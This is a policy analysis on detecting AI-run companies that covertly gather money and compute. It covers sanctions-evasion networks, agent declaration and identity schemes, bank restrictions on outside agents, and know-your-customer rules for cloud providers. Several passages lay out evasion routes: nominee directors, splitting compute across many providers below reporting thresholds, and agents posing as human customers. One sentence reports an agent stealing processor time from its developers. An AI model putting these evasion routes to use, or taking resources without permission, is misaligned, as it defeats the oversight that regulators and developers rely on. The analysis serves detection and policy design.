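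The monthly total has barely changed since then. FinCEN found a further $14.7 billion between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026). That is about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024, even though the Trump administration began a "maximum pressure" campaign against Iran in February 2025. FinCEN also found that the methods had stayed much the same. The comparison gives no sign of a large loss to Iran, but it is rough, because FinCEN may have selected the transactions differently, and the total can rise either because Iran moves more money or because banks report more of it.

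During 2026, Treasury put more pressure on institutions that many front companies share. In August it proposed cutting off Banque Misr's five branches in the Emirates from the American financial system. *Treasury uncovers nearly $15B in possible Iranian shadow banking networks* (Christenson, 2026) reports that 103 suspected companies had moved about $1.8 billion through the bank in two and a half years, and that the ban had not taken effect by late November. FinCEN advertised possible rewards for informants in September, and OFAC sanctioned dozens more people and companies on November 23, according to *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026). FinCEN's figures end in August, so they cannot show whether these measures are working.

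### A7 and its sub-agents

A7 is a Kremlin-backed payments company led by Ilan Shor, a convicted fraudster who is under sanctions. It charges customers to help them evade sanctions. For example, a sanctioned Russian factory that wants foreign machine parts could pay A7 in roubles, and a company abroad would then pay the supplier in dollars for what looks like an ordinary purchase. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that A7 uses hundreds of these companies, known as sub-agents, so that no Russian or sanctioned customer appears in the payment chain.

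OFAC listed several A7 companies on August 14, 2025. Five months later, A7 claimed to process over 2,000 transactions a day and put its total volume at more than 7.5 trillion roubles, or $91.5 billion. That equals about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). A7 has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but FinCEN's investigation found that the sub-agents had processed more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026. This is less than a fifth of what A7 claimed, though the two figures may not cover the same business. Neither is broken down by month, so they don't show how much business A7 lost after August 2025, but it clearly kept operating.

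Leaks added to the evidence from bank records. In September 2025, the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic published findings from leaked files of Shor's companies that discussed the companies' use of cryptocurrency. Someone with access to one set of files can expose more of a network than a bank that sees only one sub-agent's payments.

A related case shows more clearly how fast a replacement can appear. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the website and servers of Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, and froze more than $26 million. A new exchange, Grinex, was in business within weeks. According to the US Treasury, Garantex's managers moved customers' deposits to Grinex, which handled billions of dollars' worth of transactions before OFAC listed it in August, about five months after the seizure. A rouble-backed token issued by Old Vector, one of the A7 companies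 on the same list, helped customers recover money they had lost access to.

On October 1, 2026, OFAC listed the A7 network as a whole, and FinCEN proposed banning transfers of funds connected with its sub-agents. A ban covering anyone who acts as an A7 sub-agent could in principle apply to companies formed after the rule. But banks would still have to recognise a new sub-agent when it opened an account, and it would have no history to compare with FinCEN's published warning signs.

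### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea earns money from IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains how this developed. The UN Security Council ordered countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, and the pandemic then cut off much of the remaining income from work abroad. The regime turned to remote jobs. Thousands of North Koreans now do these jobs from places such as China, Russia and Southeast Asia, and one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year.

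The workers are citizens of a state that can punish them and their families, which makes them fairly easy to control. But the workers also need help from outsiders. In July 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to prison for helping them get jobs at 309 American companies. She kept the laptops that employers sent to the supposed employees and connected them to the internet at her home, so that the workers could log in from abroad and seem to be in the United States. FBI agents who searched her home in October 2023 found over 90 laptops. The Justice Department said that the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million over about three years.

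One helper's arrest exposed false employees at hundreds of firms that had noticed nothing wrong, or at least hadn't connected their cases. North Korea lost little money. The court ordered her to forfeit about $285,000 due to the workers, less than 2% of the scheme's revenue. No public count shows how many of the workers soon found other jobs. North Korea also has a much larger source of money. Hackers linked to the country stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*.

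### Why losing a company costs so little

The losses are small partly because front companies hold each payment only briefly. Suppose a front company passes on $50 million a year and keeps each payment for two days. Its account then holds about $270,000 on an average day. If a bank freezes the account, the network loses that balance, about half a percent of the year's payments, plus perhaps a few thousand dollars to form another company. The network loses more if it cannot replace the company quickly, because its customers' payments have to wait.

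Tankers are much more expensive to replace than companies. Iran depends on a "shadow fleet" of hundreds of ships whose owners hide where the oil comes from. In FinCEN's 2024 data, about $93 million went to law firms' accounts for buying oil vessels, enough for about three ships at the $29 million one buyer paid for a single ship. Russia uses a similar fleet. Owners can change a ship's name and flag but not its official identification number, so exposing a ship does more lasting damage than exposing a company. Buying another ship also requires a seller and usually lawyers. In 2026, FinCEN announced that Treasury had sanctioned Karnakis and Karnakis, a law firm in Panama and Greece, for supporting Iranian shipping.

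An AI-run entity's servers, like a sanctions evader's tankers, are harder to replace than shell companies. An agent can copy its software in minutes, but it has to buy, rent or steal the processors to run each copy.

### When faster replacement matters

AI agents could fill in company registrations much faster than people, but this would help a network only if investigators also exposed its companies quickly. Let d be the number of days a company operates before investigators expose it, and r the number of days the network needs to replace it. If exposure stops the company immediately, the network has a working company for d ÷ (d + r) of the time.

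| Days before exposure | Working time if replacement takes 60 days | Working time if replacement takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 730 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 33% | 97% |
| 2 | 3% | 67% |

The Iranian network that OFAC listed in 2025 was closest to the first row, since it had been active for about three years. At that pace, a network run by people already operates 92% of the time, so faster paperwork can add only eight percentage points. Much faster enforcement would seriously damage a slow network but do far less harm to one that could form a company in a day. Either network could also reduce its downtime by keeping spare companies ready.

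Frequent replacement also burdens the network. In the middle row, a network that wanted to keep 100 companies going and replaced each in a day would need nearly 1,200 new ones a year, each with a bank account and normally a named human. If every new director had to visit a bank in person, replacement might take weeks again. Stricter identity checks and faster investigations reinforce each other, because waiting another month for a new account hurts an agent much more if it can be found in a month.

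### Documented and predicted uses of AI

Arnold documents these networks using AI mostly for disguise. North Korean workers use generative AI to invent online profiles and write job applications, and they alter their faces during live video interviews. These methods help a human worker pass as someone else, but the worker still does the job. Arnold's most striking deepfake case, a video call that led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send criminals nearly $27 million, involved fraud rather than sanctions evasion.

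Arnold's other scenarios are mainly predictions, though the report's summary describes some of them in the present tense. In one, software forms a network of apparently unrelated shell companies, runs a basic website for each and leaves them dormant until new sanctions create a need. In another, it changes the customs description of a shipment to suit whichever port is least likely to inspect it. Arnold also expects AI to design chains of owners that are as hard as possible to trace. The source for this is Andres Knobel's article on who owns an AI-run company, which makes a legal argument and doesn't describe a case of sanctions evasion.

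These predictions are plausible, and the lack of cases is only weak evidence against them. Arnold did the research between June and November 2025, before personal agents became common, and notes that enforcement took several years to catch up after North Korea began using cryptocurrency in 2016. The Atlantic Council makes bolder predictions about swarms of agents attacking financial markets. Its main example is a suspected attack on trading models in March 2025, but the details remain confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether agents were involved.

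### What an AI-run network would gain and lack

Human helpers are a weakness in all these networks because they steal, make mistakes, leak files and give evidence. Arnold describes how errors in the registration of a ship called the MT Koti led UN investigators to evasion networks they had not known about. An AI agent could check its paperwork more carefully and give each company a different address. Copies of the agent would not need a share of the profits, and FinCEN's reward for informants would not tempt them. Arnold expects that arresting the people in charge may not stop such a network, because the software that does the work can be copied and continue without them.

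But when software replaces people, the AI supplier and the cloud provider become witnesses. Business partners are also harder to change than addresses. Iran's likely shell companies sent 82% of their money to other likely shells, and 96% of all the payments in FinCEN's 2024 data involved Hong Kong, Singapore or the Emirates. An entity that wants a lot of compute must likewise pay one of the firms that sell it, unless it steals computing time. Even if it formed a thousand companies, most of its payments could still go to the same few suppliers.

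An AI-run network would also usually lack a state's protection. The Zarringhalams' exchange houses were in Iran, and Russia used its Security Council veto in March 2024 to end the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea. An agent on rented servers depends on a cloud provider that has to obey local courts. An agent that a government ran or sheltered could have both a state's protection and the speed of software.

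Investigators also lack a legal starting point. They can use the 50% rule against Viktor because he is on a sanctions list, but nobody has listed the inactive director or her company, and growing quickly with legally earned money is not grounds for American sanctions. Even a list that could include software might not help. In 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that ran partly on smart contracts that nobody could change. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the law did not let OFAC block those contracts, because nobody owned them and so they were not property. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The inactive director's company would be easier to block, since it owns servers and shares and has accounts at four banks.

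Instead of pursuing each company in a network, authorities could act against a bank that many of the companies use, as Treasury proposed to do with Banque Misr. This is practical only when the authorities can accept the consequences of cutting off the bank's branches. A large American bank or cloud provider that served a thousand AI-run companies would also have millions of honest customers, so a government would need the provider's help to identify the AI-run companies.

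## Requiring accounts and companies to say that an AI runs them

The most direct way to find AI-run companies would be to make them declare that an AI runs them. Legislators would have to define AI operation, decide what a declaration must contain and appoint someone to check it. They would also have to deal with entities that have something to hide and so may not declare.

### Who starts, changes and stops a transaction

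A program's sophistication is a poor guide to whether it runs an account. Gong's (2026) test in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* is whether a program can initiate a transaction, or materially shape one, on someone else's behalf. A simple script that controls a wallet may meet this test, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. Similarly, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, notes in a guide for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

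Gong's threshold would cover very many businesses, since many let a program pay some of their bills. A narrower test would depend on who in practice starts transactions, who can change their terms and who can stop them. An account would count as AI-run if, over the previous three months, software started most of the spending and set its terms, and nobody who could stop it was monitoring it.

The test measures spending by value, which can give a very different result from counting payments. If an agent makes 1,000 payments of $50 and the director studies and signs one payment of $500,000, the agent has made 99.9% of the payments but spent only about 9% of the money.

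| Case | Starts transactions | Changes their terms | Stops them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting assistant that suggests transfers | The owner | The owner | The owner | Human-run |
| Trading program watched by staff | The program | The program, within limits set by staff | Staff on duty | Human-run, with automation |
| Company whose director approves everything unread | The agent | The agent | Nobody in practice | AI-run |

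The budgeting assistant would be more like the trading program if its owner let it transfer spare cash without asking. The trading program places far more orders than anyone could approve, but staff choose its strategy, watch its positions and can switch it off. If the firm dismissed those staff and left the program running, the account would become AI-run without any change to the software.

The unread approvals are the difficult case, because on paper the director has every power in the table. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the two kinds of human control in the OCC's guide. With a "human in the loop", someone reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", someone actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A declaration form could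 offer these two answers and "neither". Because the approvals are unread, "neither" would be correct, but the director would probably tick "human in the loop".

The approval record might reveal when a person is approving an AI agent's requests without reading them. If a careful reviewer would refuse 1% of the requests, the chance that they approve 500 in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. An unbroken run of that length, with each approval given within seconds, is therefore good evidence that the person isn't reading them, unless the agent is so reliable that there was nothing to refuse. A bank could check by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that any attentive person would reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays.

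### What a declaration would contain

"An AI runs this account" would tell a supervisor very little if millions of accounts said the same. The declaration would need to name the operator, the model, the agent's authority, its limits and whoever can revoke its permissions. The inactive director's company could truthfully give these answers:

| Item | Truthful answer | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
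| Operator, who sets the agent's instructions | The director, who last changed them in April | The AI supplier |
| Model | Product, version and supplier | The AI supplier |
| Authority | Pay suppliers, rent servers, buy shares | The company's banks and broker |
| Limits | None beyond the account balance | The company's banks |
| Who can revoke the permissions | The director | Her bank, by asking her to pause the agent briefly |

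The operator is the most useful entry because a supervisor could search for everything that one operator runs. The date of the last human instruction would be almost as useful, since it would show whether the owner adjusts the agent every week or has forgotten it.

The model is the hardest entry to keep accurate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary household assistant that gets permission to improve a slow internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and brings in a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Suppliers also update models, and users change their instructions, so even a single long-lived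 agent may have little in common with the one its owner declared. It is more practical to register the authority the agents share and record which of them used it.

### Identifiers and signed permissions

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which links to facts about both that aircraft and all aircraft of its type. An AI agent's identifier could link to safety certificates, past incidents and a contact who can shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, such as in financial transactions.

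An identifier doesn't prove that anyone authorised the agent. Tobin South and colleagues address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) by extending the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Their scheme uses three digitally signed records, or tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. In the third, the delegation token, the user authorises that agent to do certain things until a certain date.

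Suppose a shop owner lets an agent pay invoices from two suppliers until the end of the month. The agent presents the tokens to the bank, which checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the owner's permission covers the payment. If the agent tries to buy shares, the bank refuses. The owner never gives the agent a password, and the bank has a record of who authorised what.

This would let the bank see whether an agent was following its instructions or exceeding them, which are two of the possible explanations for a company's rapid growth. It would help less when an owner signs a very broad permission and never checks again. A nominee can also sign a delegation token as easily as a cheque.

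### Know your agent

Banks and card networks want to build such checks into payments. At a conference in September 2026, Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese company Ant Digital Technologies, said they need to find out who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. Gordon (2026) reports in *Know your agent* that Ant International, a payments company in the same group, had just begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a common framework. The framework is meant to let card networks, digital wallets and online marketplaces recognise trusted agents from one another's systems. The companies are working through an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened.

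This design is attractive because a few networks that already handle shops' payments could investigate every agent, so each shop would not have to. The networks could also see one agent's purchases at thousands of shops, and would be in a good position to notice several agents with the same operator.

But the companies are trying to make agent payments safe and convenient, and have no particular reason to measure what an agent accumulates. A network could correctly recognise the inactive director's agent as a trusted product with a verified owner and approve everything it bought. The network would also see only card purchases, and the company might make its largest payments, for servers and shares, by bank transfer. Know-your-agent checks could give a supervisor excellent data, but only if a law required the networks to add up each operator's activity and report it.

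A bank that has identified an agent still doesn't know what the agent will do next. Gordon quotes an International Monetary Fund note from April, which observed that the same prompt can lead an agent to different answers, whereas payment systems depend on predictable rules. Bian concluded that banks need to know their agents "much more than you know your customers".

### A company designed for AI managers

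Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The founders would have to disclose who owned it, and a change of owner would take effect only after public registration.

When an A-corp is formed, one AI manager receives a master key, a secret code with which it can sign any action the company may legally take. The manager can issue tokens with fewer permissions to other agents. In the example of the slow internet connection, one copy of the assistant might be able to inspect the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A public registry would store the matching codes used to check signatures. A bank could then confirm within milliseconds that an agent acted for a particular A-corp. If the registry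 also listed permissions, the bank could confirm that the agent was allowed to commit the company to, say, up to $10,000.

The law would treat every signed action as the A-corp's own. The company could not blame a subordinate agent for exceeding its authority, because the law would not recognise that agent as a separate actor. Every signature would also leave a record that investigators could follow from the action to the master key and then to the human owner.

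Arbel and colleagues call tying each action to a human "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can influence the agents directly when no human can control them. They expect this sorting to happen without anyone examining the agents' goals. An agent needs money and compute to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives its key to an agent with different goals may lose everything, so it has reason to share control only with agents it trusts. A-corps whose managers choose badly run out of money. Those that survive should behave like single actors, and a court could influence them by threatening to seize their assets.

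This is the most ambitious proposal for cases where no human is effectively in charge. It depends on the agent keeping its wealth inside the A-corp, where a court can reach it. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent without an A-corp would struggle to buy compute, because sellers prefer customers they can sue. But a seller that is paid in advance has little need to sue, so this preference alone may not stop such an agent from buying compute.

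Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary system would fail, so they propose a mandatory one. An AI agent that takes economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered A-corp and show its credentials, and businesses that deal with agents would have to check them. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for any harm, unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate finance, and presenting false credentials could be a crime. People acting for themselves would face no new checks. A lighter version would apply only to risky fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

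The registry would be the first official list of AI-run companies. It would put the inactive director's company in the right category, with her as owner and an AI as manager. However, the proposal doesn't require A-corps to list their assets, so a supervisor would still need bank and broker records to learn how much each one had gathered. One owner could also form many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees, capital requirements and inconvenience to discourage this, and point out that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T isn't trying to stay below a disclosure threshold. An entity trying to do so would willingly pay for seven registrations, and using seven different nominee owners would stop the registry from linking them.

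An A-corp's owner also has no duty to pay attention, since A-corps are meant to let agents work without continuous human oversight. The director's neglect would become lawful and perhaps common. That is a reasonable tradeoff if supervisors use the list, because a declared AI-run company that grows very large is at least not covert.

### What American regulators and banks did in 2026

American regulators have written more about banks' own use of AI than about AI systems that use banks' services. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on statistical and financial models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic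 or financial theory behind it. A simple program that can make payments could therefore be excluded for either reason. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argued that bankers would have to resolve many of the concerns about agents on their own.

The OCC's examiner guide, *Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on November 4. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. The guide covers a bank's own systems in sixteen areas, including purpose, human control, testing and vendors. Before deploying an agent, a bank may record what the agent is for, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it could take and when a human should review or suspend it. The bank may also keep a complete inventory that assigns each system an owner.

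This comes close to the declaration a supervisor would want from the inactive director's company, but the guide applies it to the bank rather than the bank's customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the guide mentions outside agents mainly as something a bank's plans for handling failures may address, and it creates no enforceable requirements. In a footnote, the OCC discloses that AI helped prepare the guide and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

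Three banks had already set limits on outside AI agents in October, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its platforms, though customers can share limited, read-only data with some approved providers. Bank of America is restricting agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would block outside agents until it had finished its own protective tools, and warned that rogue agents could number in the thousands.

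The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Customers leave large sums in accounts that pay little or no interest, and an agent could move the money to accounts that pay more. Albu cites a finding by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The worry about liability is real, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. But banks are poorly placed to decide alone which agents deserve access, because they profit from blocking honest ones.

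### Will only the honest declare?

The main objection to compulsory declaration is that an AI secretly gathering resources will ignore it. Human criminals don't declare themselves, and an AI agent that can invent fake people could also claim to be human. Arbel and colleagues add that the other party to a deal may not want to know whether it is dealing with an AI. A money launderer prefers anonymous partners, and an ordinary business may avoid asking because checks cost money and could drive customers away.

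Honest declarations would still make the search easier. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI-run companies, of which 100 are secretly accumulating wealth. If no company declares, any AI-run company an investigator finds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of the 100. If 95% of the honest companies declare and none of the 100 do, about 5,000 honest companies remain undeclared, and any undeclared AI-run company the investigator finds has about a 1 in 50 chance of being one of the 100.

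A duty to declare would also make concealment an offence. The company with the inactive director has so far broken no law, but if it falsely told its bank that a human made its decisions, the bank could report the lie and investigators could pursue it as an offence.

Refusing service to undeclared agents could lead the less determined ones to declare themselves. Suppose an agent gains g each year by hiding, and the services available only to declared agents are worth s a year to it. Let q be the chance that someone detects a hidden agent during the year, and L what the agent loses if detected. Declaring is the better choice if s + qL > g, or equivalently if q > (g − s)/L.

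Suppose an entity gains $20,000 a year by hiding that an AI runs it, and would lose $100,000 if detected. If declaring brings no benefit, counterparties must detect more than 20% of undeclared agents each year to make declaring the better choice. If declaring brings services worth $15,000, a detection rate above 5% is enough. If declaring instead costs the entity $30,000 because banks turn it away, the required rate rises to 50%. No detection rate would be high enough for an entity that gains $1 million by hiding, so refusal of service mainly works on people with ordinary reasons to avoid filing a declaration.

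This reply depends on counterparties detecting undeclared agents, which they currently do unreliably. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) shows that banks notice some, but bank executives have admitted that they struggle to tell whose agent is whose. Detection should become more likely as an AI-run entity grows and deals with more counterparties. If each of 50 counterparties has an independent 2% chance of noticing an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would be lower if many of them used the same detection software, because an agent that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

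Declaring that an AI runs an account or company must also bring a benefit. A-corps would offer limited liability and contracts that courts enforce, and card networks could offer smoother payments. Citi, by contrast, would refuse a payment from an outside agent that identified itself, but might let it through if the agent successfully posed as the customer.

Finally, the rule would have to cover every large market. Gong expects agent finance to develop first in decentralised finance, where people trade and lend through smart contracts, because an agent needs only a wallet to take part. An agent that could earn, save and buy compute there would lose little if it were refused elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues hope that if a few large countries required registration, others would follow to keep access to those countries' markets. That pressure seems more likely to work on suppliers that need American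 or European customers than on a trading program on a public blockchain.

### Do bans make agents pose as their owners?

If a bank refuses all agents, a customer who wants one to pay bills can give up, change banks or give the agent a password. Sharing the password is easiest, and it makes the agent look like the customer. Bans therefore probably encourage some impersonation, but no published figures show how much. Agents were already using customers' passwords when the banks announced their restrictions, so the October reports cannot separate cause from effect.

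Budgeting apps offer a precedent for requiring software to identify itself. For years, many of them collected customers' bank passwords and logged in as the customer, and banks sometimes blocked them. Since 2019, European Union rules have required licensed apps to identify themselves to the bank with a digital certificate, and have generally required banks to give them access when the customer agrees. Licensed apps no longer have to log in as the customer, though their makers and the banks still argue about the quality of the connections.

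Under a similar bargain, banks would give narrow permissions to agents that declare themselves and block those that impersonate customers. Bank of America's policy allows for this, since a human could approve each payment that a declared agent prepared. Daly (2026) suggests in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that digital identities and better management of agents could solve many of the banks' problems. Courts may force a decision. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law and possibly lead to lawsuits.

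A short ban is defensible while banks build the necessary checks, but a long one would give developers a reason to make their agents type, pause and move the cursor like people. An AI-run entity that secretly gathers resources could use the same disguise.

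## Identifying the buyers of computing power

An AI agent needs processors to run on, however well it imitates its owner at the bank. Most businesses rent them from a cloud firm, which may charge by the hour or the minute. The bank sees only the payment. Suppose the company with the inactive director pays a cloud firm $30,000 in one month, and an AI processor costs $2 an hour. The payment would cover 15,000 processor-hours, which could be about 20 processors running all month or 15,000 running for one hour. The bank's record would look the same if the company had spent the money on data storage.

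Sometimes an entity gets computing power without making a payment that the bank can see. An investor may pay the bill, a cloud firm may give a start-up free credit, or a business partner may lend spare machines. An agent can also steal processor time, as ROME did from its developers. To learn how much computing power an entity controls, a supervisor needs records from the firms that own or run the processors.

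### What a provider can see

A cloud firm learns a lot about its customers through normal business, as Egan and Heim (2023) explain in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It knows how many processors of which type a customer has ordered, how they are networked and how long they have run. It can also see who pays, where the customer logs in from and how much data moves in and out. It doesn't need to read the customer's code or data for any of this, and it may be unable to, because some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

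Without inspecting a customer's work, a provider can only guess at its purpose. Hundreds of processors with very fast links between them, all busy for weeks, suggest that the customer is training a model. Processors that get busier during office hours are more likely to be answering users' requests. Egan and Heim think such patterns could be a helpful starting point, but warn that providers will struggle to verify what customers say they are doing.

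How much computing power a customer buys matters more for detecting secret accumulation than what the customer uses it for. Providers measure the amount accurately because they bill for it. Like banks, however, they would see only the director's name on the account and not who makes the decisions.

### Two proposals to check cloud customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the American government extend know-your-customer (KYC) rules from banks to compute providers. Once a customer's use approached a threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask what the compute was for. It would report customers with high-risk features such as an unclear source of funding. Egan and Heim also considered AI agents that acquire compute on their own, for instance to copy themselves, and wanted providers to ensure that every customer was a legitimate legal entity.

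That check would stop a program with no company behind it, but the inactive director's company would pass and probably wouldn't face the check at all. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. At $30,000 a month, the company would take about 139 years to spend that much. Compute has become cheaper since 2023, but a threshold designed to identify the makers of leading models is still far too high to catch a company that runs a few dozen agents.

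The Commerce Department proposed a different rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud firms to run a written, risk-based programme to identify customers, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that the duty extended to foreign resellers, and that firms would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The identity checks did not depend on a high compute threshold, but they targeted foreign customers, so an American company with an inactive director would again have faced little scrutiny.

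Comments on the rule closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it in January 2025. Congress does not seem to have enacted a general scheme like Egan and Heim's either. The United States does, however, require KYC for some compute in China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters seeking a licence to ship certain chips there must show that the buyer will screen remote users.

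### Rules aimed at China

Most American action on computing power since then has aimed to keep the best processors from Chinese companies. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

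Commerce narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that reflects a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Commerce counts use across data centres that share work and data as a unified whole. Data centres and chip exporters must also check whether customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the restricted countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

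This is close to a KYC rule for compute, and it requires firms to check the customer's parent company as well as the customer. But the firms are checking for a link to particular countries. The inactive director's company has no such link, so its provider could stop checking at that point.

The new rule controls the supply of chips to the data centre because existing law does not explicitly cover remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority over that access. The House passed it on January 12 (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it was still moving through Congress in late July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, said it supported efforts in Congress to put the remote-access rules into law (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push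 aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where advanced chips are. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and "ping" checks. In a typical ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. Congress was still considering the bill on December 3, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026).

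Nvidia is already introducing some tracking through Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia will make it compulsory for specialist cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips. Location records could expose a smuggled chip, but they don't identify the person or program using it, and every processor that the inactive director's company rents could be in a lawful data centre in Virginia.

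### Sixteen processors from each of fifty providers

Suppose an AI-run entity wants 800 processors, each rated at 15,000 on Commerce's measure, slightly below the rating of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Their combined rating is 12 million, the level above which Commerce considers compute significant. The entity rents 16 processors from each of 50 providers, so each provider sees 2% of the total. Those 16 typically fill two servers and would cost about $23,000 a month at $2 per processor per hour, an unremarkable bill for a start-up. Unless the providers run their sites as one system, the rule on linked data centres wouldn't count the processors together, even if the entity were Chinese.

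How much an entity loses by splitting its computing depends on the job. Processors training one large model must constantly exchange results, so spreading them over 50 sites would slow the work badly. But each server can run its own copies of an agent, and the copies may need to exchange only a few messages. An entity that wanted a large workforce of agents would therefore lose little by splitting. Egan and Heim foresaw developers breaking projects into pieces below the threshold, much as people broke up their transactions once American banks had to report those above $10,000.

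Now suppose that all 50 providers send each customer's identity and processor-hours to a shared register.

| How the entity opened its accounts | What the register would show |
|---|---|
| One company with 50 accounts | One customer with 800 processors |
| 50 companies with the same registered owner | A total of 800, if the register records owners |
| 50 companies with 50 nominees | 50 small customers with no obvious connection |

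The register would be very effective in the first case and might be enough in the second. In the third, an analyst would have to search for shared funding or logins, with the same risk of false links as there is among shareholders. Even if the analyst reached the correct total of 800, they would not know from it whether a human was in charge.

The register would also have to include very small customers. If providers reported only customers renting 100 or more processors, none of the 50 accounts would appear. If the threshold were 10, the entity could avoid being reported by renting nine from each of 89 providers. Egan and Heim point out that antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud firms can tell each other, so the firms might not be able to build such a register themselves. A government office could collect the reports instead.

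### How the checks have performed against smugglers

Chip exporters already have to consider who is buying and where the chips will end up, so smuggling cases give some idea of how well such checks work. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* values the chips in a March case against three people, apparently the same case, at $2.5 billion. At an illustrative $40,000 each, that would be over 60,000 processors.

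Johnson cites reports of deals worth even more, $12 billion, between Nvidia and Singapore-based Megaspeed. Some of the chips may have gone to China, but the number is unknown.

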